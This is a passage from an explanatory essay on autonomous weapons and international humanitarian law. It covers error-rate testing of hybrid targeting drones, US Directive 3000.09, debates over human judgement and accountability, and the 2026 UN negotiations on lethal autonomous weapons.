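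| Limits on local changes | Commanders may widen the 500-metre zone around hospitals but not shrink it | Any change outside the limits |

Establishing error rates takes the most work. To support a false-permission rate below 1% for five kinds of protected object in four environments, the reviewer needs 20 × 300 = 6,000 independent trials without an error. A rate below 0.1% needs 60,000. These results apply only to the version of the network that was tested. Retraining can change any of the weights, and a new version with the same overall accuracy may make different mistakes. If the old version mislabelled 1% of ambulances and 3% of buses, and the new one does the reverse, the average could stay the same even though ambulances are mislabelled three times as often. An army that retrains its drones every week to keep up with enemy camouflage can't repeat 6,000 independent trials each time. It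 would have to retrain less often, accept weaker evidence or restrict the drones to places with few civilians.

Rule changes are easier to handle. No legal office could repeat a full review each time commanders rewrite their rules of engagement, but reviewers can approve limits in advance, like those in the last row of the table, and engineers can prove that every setting within those limits only adds vetoes. Changes to the encoded law should always go back to the reviewers.

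### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, including against adaptive enemies, to show that a weapon works as intended and that failures are unlikely and limited in their consequences.

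Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 update to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* created a working group to support these officials, who still make the decision. Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. These criteria are close to the triggers in the table above, but they don't specify how much retraining is substantial. For a hybrid system, a measured rise in errors on protected objects would be a better test than the amount of code or the number of weights that changed.

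The senior review is not required for certain automatic defences that an operator supervises, or for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Most "last mile" drones of the kind both sides use in Ukraine would count as semi-autonomous, so the scrutiny a weapon receives depends on how "autonomous" is defined. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about that definition.

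The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year after that. The memorandum aims to speed up the use of AI but also calls for rigorous testing and standard test methods. No public record shows that the Pentagon had issued the new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available to the public.

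*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved a defence bill in June that would make the review process a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. The bill would also require the military to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central list of failures and near misses. A rule component's trace would supply much of the logic for those records. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon.

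The Pentagon seems to have too few people to run the 6,000 trials for each new version of a network. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the Pentagon's independent test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track weapons programmes in February 2026, and Liang reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports from a government audit that the division that coordinates responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April.

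Outsiders would find it hard to check the directive's review. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on how the review applied to any particular weapon.

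## Whether passing the checks amounts to obeying the law

A drone strike can pass every onboard legal check, and lawyers may still disagree about whether it was lawful. The checks may have relied on wrong facts, but lawyers also interpret the law of armed conflict differently. Some ask only whether the attack met the law's standards, while others hold that a person must make each legal judgement. The ICRC and many states want strict limits on the machine so that it has few judgements to get wrong.

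### The attack as the test

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013), Michael Schmitt answered Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban the year before. He distinguished between a weapon being unlawful in itself and a particular use of it being unlawful. In a desert or at sea, with no civilians present, an army may lawfully use a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. With the American military lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, he also argued in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that every attack still results from a human decision, because people program the weapon and choose to launch it.

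On this view, a legal filter is just one way of keeping attacks lawful, and an army with no filter but much better cameras might follow the law just as well.

The law also tolerates some honest mistakes. A pilot who does everything feasible to verify a target and still hits an ambulance has not necessarily broken the law. It is unclear how far this applies to a drone with a measured error rate. If tests show that the drone will attack 3% of the ambulances it sees, and it will see 200 on a road during a campaign, the commander should expect it to attack about six. Each of those strikes would result from a mistaken label, but the commander could foresee the approximate total before launch. Armies seldom have such a precise figure for pilots' mistakes. A commander who has one for the drone can hardly call the six strikes bad luck, and ought to reduce the error rate or keep the drone away from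 the road.

Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, defends a more guarded version of this view in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014). He sees advantages in a weapon that has no fear and can hold fire until the last moment, and he does not read the law as requiring a person to make every targeting decision. But he stresses that the military advantage of a strike keeps changing with both sides' plans, so a machine that assesses proportionality would need constant updates. The convoy drone's orders might give the trucks a high value because they are carrying shells to a battle. If the battle ends an hour after launch and the enemy is jamming the radio, the drone will keep weighing civilian deaths against an advantage that no longer exists, and its trace will show the strike as proportionate.

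### Judgements that people must make themselves

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that good results are not enough, because the law of armed conflict and human rights law both presuppose human judgement. He holds that killing someone is arbitrary unless a person has considered the decision. He compares this to a trial by an automatic procedure, which might reach accurate verdicts but would still deny the accused a hearing before people able to weigh the case.

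The wording of Article 57 partly supports this, since it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sharkey's objection is narrower. His 2012 article separates an easy proportionality problem, choosing the weapon that does the least harm, from a hard one, deciding whether the military gain justifies the civilian deaths. He accepts that software can help choose the weapon, but holds that only a person can decide whether to use it.

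How well a hybrid design satisfies this view depends on when people make their judgements. The lawyer who approved the rules considered military trucks in general, and the commander who approved the mission considered this zone on this day, but neither considered the third truck in the convoy. A trace lists which predicates held, but it isn't evidence that anyone thought about the people in the truck. Having an operator approve each strike, with enough time to think, would come much closer to what Asaro wants. The rules would then aid that person's judgement.

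If the argument requires someone to consider every target separately, it would also rule out artillery fire that the law allows. A gun crew that shells a set of coordinates has judged the place, not each soldier in it. Article 57 identifies who bears the duty but does not specify when they must decide.

A legal judgement made before an attack may no longer hold if the facts change. The treaty requires an attack to be cancelled once it "becomes apparent" that it is unlawful, but does not specify to whom this must be apparent. On a jammed drone, the evidence may reach the software but no human being. If the duty lapsed in that case, an army could escape it by cutting the link. It seems better to read the article as requiring the commander to arrange beforehand for the software to react, and as making the commander responsible if the arrangement was inadequate. Checks during the mission would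 then be close to compulsory for a drone without a link, but they would not replace the commander's own assessment.

### Limits on target, place, time and scale

The ICRC agrees that the duties belong to people, and focuses on the conditions in which people can carry them out. Its 2021 position called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also recommended that humans supervise these weapons and be able to intervene.

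In its working paper for the last expert session in Geneva, the ICRC (2026) proposed that a treaty ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. Associated Press' *UN warns world is 'dangerously close' to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) reports that the ICRC and the United Nations renewed their joint appeal for bans and restrictions that August, but did not ask for a blanket ban.

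These proposals would remove many of the predicates that neural components supply worst. A drone that may not aim at people has no need to decide whether someone with a shovel is a fighter. If it may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, it has no need to decide whether soldiers are using a school. Several of the remaining limits call for very simple rules:

| Limit | What the drone needs to enforce it | Does it depend on the neural component? |
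|---|---|---|
| At most two strikes | A counter | No |
| No strikes after 18:00 | A clock | No |
| No strikes outside a marked area | A reliable position | Not if it navigates by satellite, but jamming can affect it |
| Tanks only | A correct label | Yes |
| No civilians nearby | Observation before launch and during the mission | Yes, once the drone is on its own |

Limits also reduce the harm a poor network can do. If the commander confines the drone that attacks 3% of ambulances to a one-hour mission on a track that two ambulances use, the expected number of ambulances hit falls from six to 0.06, although the network is no better. If the drone is limited to two strikes, it can make at most two wrongful ones, even if its network labels every vehicle as a tank.

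When a drone operates under tight limits, a counter, a clock and a boundary provide much of the control needed, so the drone has little need for the defeasible rules or proportionality formulas of more elaborate designs. Under loose limits, it needs those rules but often lacks the facts to apply them. Even tight limits leave some cases unresolved, such as when a tank's crew surrenders or a family walks past the tank.

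### Whether judgement can be written as rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue more generally in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement. They think moral judgement takes some further ability, such as revising principles and verdicts in light of each other, seeing a fact as morally important, moral imagination, or having moral experiences. They hold that robots cannot have these abilities even in principle, and so cannot replicate human moral judgement.

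Although their argument is about morality, and much of the law of armed conflict already consists of rules, it also applies wherever the law uses words that call for judgement, such as "excessive" and "feasible". Their claim about rules is stronger than their claim about robots. The claim about rules does not apply to a network trained on experienced officers' verdicts, because such a network follows no written list of rules.

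They add that even a robot that made decisions at least as well as a person would not make them for the right reasons. A hybrid's trace may contain a good reason, such as "hospital within the blast radius", but the software does not care about the patients. This may be a sound moral objection to the weapon, but it has little bearing on whether a strike is lawful. A soldier who spares a hospital only because he fears prison has still complied with the law.

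A defender of legal filters can reply that a filter need not judge everything. Each rule only has to pick out some unlawful attacks:

rule catches a → F(a)

The formula implies nothing about actions the rule does not block, so a list of such rules can be useful even if it is very incomplete. Arkin has used the term "bounded morality" to describe a machine whose competence is similarly limited to a narrow set of situations.

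The reply works well for places and weapons. A drone can follow a list of no-strike coordinates without understanding why a museum matters, because the people who drew up the list made that judgment. Software can also block the release of any munition on a list of banned types, though it is simpler not to load one.

Rule-based checks work badly for surrender. The rule is short, but the drone has to recognise that someone has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, and nobody can list every way of doing that. Programmers can substitute a broader prohibition, such as never aiming at people. A drone following that rule will not deliberately target a soldier on foot who has surrendered, but it may still fire at a truck whose driver is climbing out with raised arms.

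A broader rule can also replace the proportionality test by forbidding any strike expected to cause a civilian casualty. Applying it requires a good casualty estimate but no judgment of the target's military value. Once a commander allows even one expected death, someone or something has to decide whether the military advantage justifies it, and a partial list of prohibitions isn't enough to make that decision.

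If a drone fires whenever an attack breaks none of its rules, its designers have treated an incomplete list of rules as complete. An incomplete list is safe only if a person decides that the attack is lawful. That person can be an operator who approves the strike, or a commander who has confined the mission so tightly that nearly everything the drone could attack is a lawful target.

### Who answers when a false permission kills

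Suppose the drone hits an ambulance near the convoy and kills two medics. Every rule on board permitted the strike. Investigators recover the trace, the image and the test reports, which could point in several directions:

| What the records show | Whose decision comes into question | What could make it more than a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The rules left out the protection of ambulances | The author of the rules and the lawyer who approved them | They knew about the gap and left it |
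| The network made an error that tests had found to be common | The commander who chose that road | The commander had the figure and accepted the deaths |
| The tests never included ambulances | The developer and the weapons reviewer | They concealed the omission |
| The orders still contained an old map | The staff who prepared the mission | They had the new map and ignored it |

The last column matters because serious war crimes generally require more than carelessness. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" for attacks on civilians. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this includes recklessness but not mere negligence. Under the International Criminal Court's usual standard, even recklessness may not be enough. A commander who read a test report and wrongly believed the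 drone was safe would probably commit no crime. The doctrine of command responsibility would not easily apply either, because it makes commanders liable for crimes that their subordinates commit, and a drone cannot commit a crime.

According to Sassòli, someone who deliberately programs a weapon to commit war crimes could be an indirect perpetrator, even if they did so before the war. If the operator knows about the programming and launches the weapon anyway, the programmer may be an accessory. Neither case covers a rule author who forgot an exception.

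Victims have had little success suing weapons makers. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives sued the American government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the claims against both because they arose from combat. The United States later agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without accepting legal liability.

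The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable for compensation if it violates the treaty, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But a reasonable mistake may not count as a violation, and then the medics' families would receive no compensation. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons whether or not anyone was at fault. This would suit hybrid systems, in which several people may each make a small, defensible decision. It would also give a ministry a financial reason to reduce the error rate.

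Traces help investigators locate the error, but they are much weaker evidence of what people knew. An army that wanted to make responsibility clear would store the test results and the commander's briefing with the trace, so that investigators could see whether anyone had passed on the 3% figure. Traces can also shift blame down the chain of command, because investigators can easily find the line that reads "operator approved", while the decision to give that operator 60 strikes an hour is in another file. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it.

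### Wider delegation and disabled vetoes

A check that works may lead an army to delegate more missions to robots, so total violations can rise even as the rate per mission falls. For example, an army whose drones break the law on 2% of missions might distrust them and fly only 50 missions, in which case it can expect one violation. If engineers then add a legal filter that cuts the rate to 0.2%, the reassured army might fly 1,000 missions and can expect two violations.

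Whether this is a change for the worse depends on what the army would have done instead of the extra 950 missions. If it would have used artillery that broke the law 1% of the time, the drones avoid about seven or eight violations. If it would have called off those attacks, the drones have added to the harm. Nobody has published measurements that settle this, so anyone who claims that the filter saves lives has to assume how many more missions it will encourage.

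The army may also switch the filter off. Matthias points out that every veto means one less target attacked, and this matters most late in a losing battle, when commanders need targets most. Switching the filter off would not make an unlawful strike legal, and the record of who did it would be valuable evidence.

There is also a legal argument for leaving a working filter on. Article 57 requires all feasible precautions, and it is hard to call a filter unfeasible when it is already installed in the drone. Lawyers debated a similar question about precision-guided bombs. Most concluded that an army that owns them has no general duty to use them, but must do so where this is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. By the same reasoning, a commander could disable a filter that blocked every strike because of a faulty sensor, but a shortage of targets would not be reason enough. Perversely, the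 argument does not apply to an army that never installs a filter.

### The 2026 negotiating text

States have debated autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement. The draft in circulation at the start of 2026, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Some of its provisions would have affected hybrid designs directly:

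| Provision in the draft | What on-board rules could contribute | What people would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Limits on area, time and number of strikes | Error rates for those conditions |
| A human assesses the legal obligations | A trace | The assessment |
| The system must not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | Locked rules | A network that does not learn during the mission |
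| Timely deactivation, or a means for the weapon to disable or destroy itself | An expiry time | A radio link, if they want to stop it sooner |
| A defined perimeter and military objects only | A boundary check | Evidence that the network recognises those objects |
| Understandable interfaces | Readable reasons for each permission | Training and time to read them |

The draft required the people in charge to understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, which they could learn by testing it, even if its network was opaque. It did not require the weapon to explain its decisions or to have a rule component that reasons about the law. A purely neural drone with a boundary, a timer and a thorough test record might comply about as well as a hybrid.

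A later draft evidently included the words "predictable" and "reliable", because the United States and Russia had them removed. 谭 (2026) summarised a Washington Post report on the talks for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety terms in UN talks on AI weapons"). The Post, citing documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, reported that diplomats from the two countries also removed passages on ethical considerations and on human review of targets that AI had identified. They did so on the last day, in a closed meeting to which each country had brought about ten lawyers.

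Predictability had been contentious for years. In an abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the law professor Rain Liivoja writes that the experts repeatedly considered "adequately predictable" without agreeing on it. For engineers, the loss of "reliable" may matter more, because a reliability requirement gives a reason to measure how often a weapon goes wrong. A commander can understand a weapon's effects and still know that it is unreliable.

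The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that the elements still required human judgement and control, and that the measures to reduce risk still depended on people being able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had removed important paragraphs at the last minute. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the result "significantly watered down".

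In another United Nations transcript, from shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch said that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, not on its purpose. The convoy drone would therefore count as an autonomous weapon if it could attack without approval, even on a day when an operator approved every strike. He distinguished a category of targets, within which the system chooses, from a specific group that people have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. An order to look for military trucks gives the drone a category. Adding a legal filter would not take the drone outside the definition, since it would still select and attack targets by itself.

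At the same meeting, Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It read the text as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. On that reading, a commander's approval of the rules and the zone could be enough. On Asaro's reading, the same phrase would require far more.

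*Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) found that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that build autonomous functions, and called for stronger technical standards and continuing legal review of systems that have changed materially.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse their elements and decide what to do next. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference launch treaty negotiations. Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted growing support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

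*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that on November 21 states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

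Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies, that it sees no convincing case for new prohibitions, and that it expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in some respects. It calls human control important but wants each state to choose the form it takes. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, and its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both positions are close to Schmitt's, and under either one a state could treat its on-board rules as part of its human control.

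Austria told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control, and warned that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Britain and China welcomed the experts' report and wanted the work to continue within the convention by consensus. China supported the further development of rules there. In its statement, Britain stressed legal, military and technical expertise and broad support, and did not call for a binding treaty.

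Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the question at the UN Security Council. The title of her statement (ICRC, 2026) says that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". On December 3, the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would not stop an army from sending the drone after the convoy's trucks. For now, a state that wants to do so has to decide whether its rules, its limits and its commander's judgement are enough to satisfy existing law.
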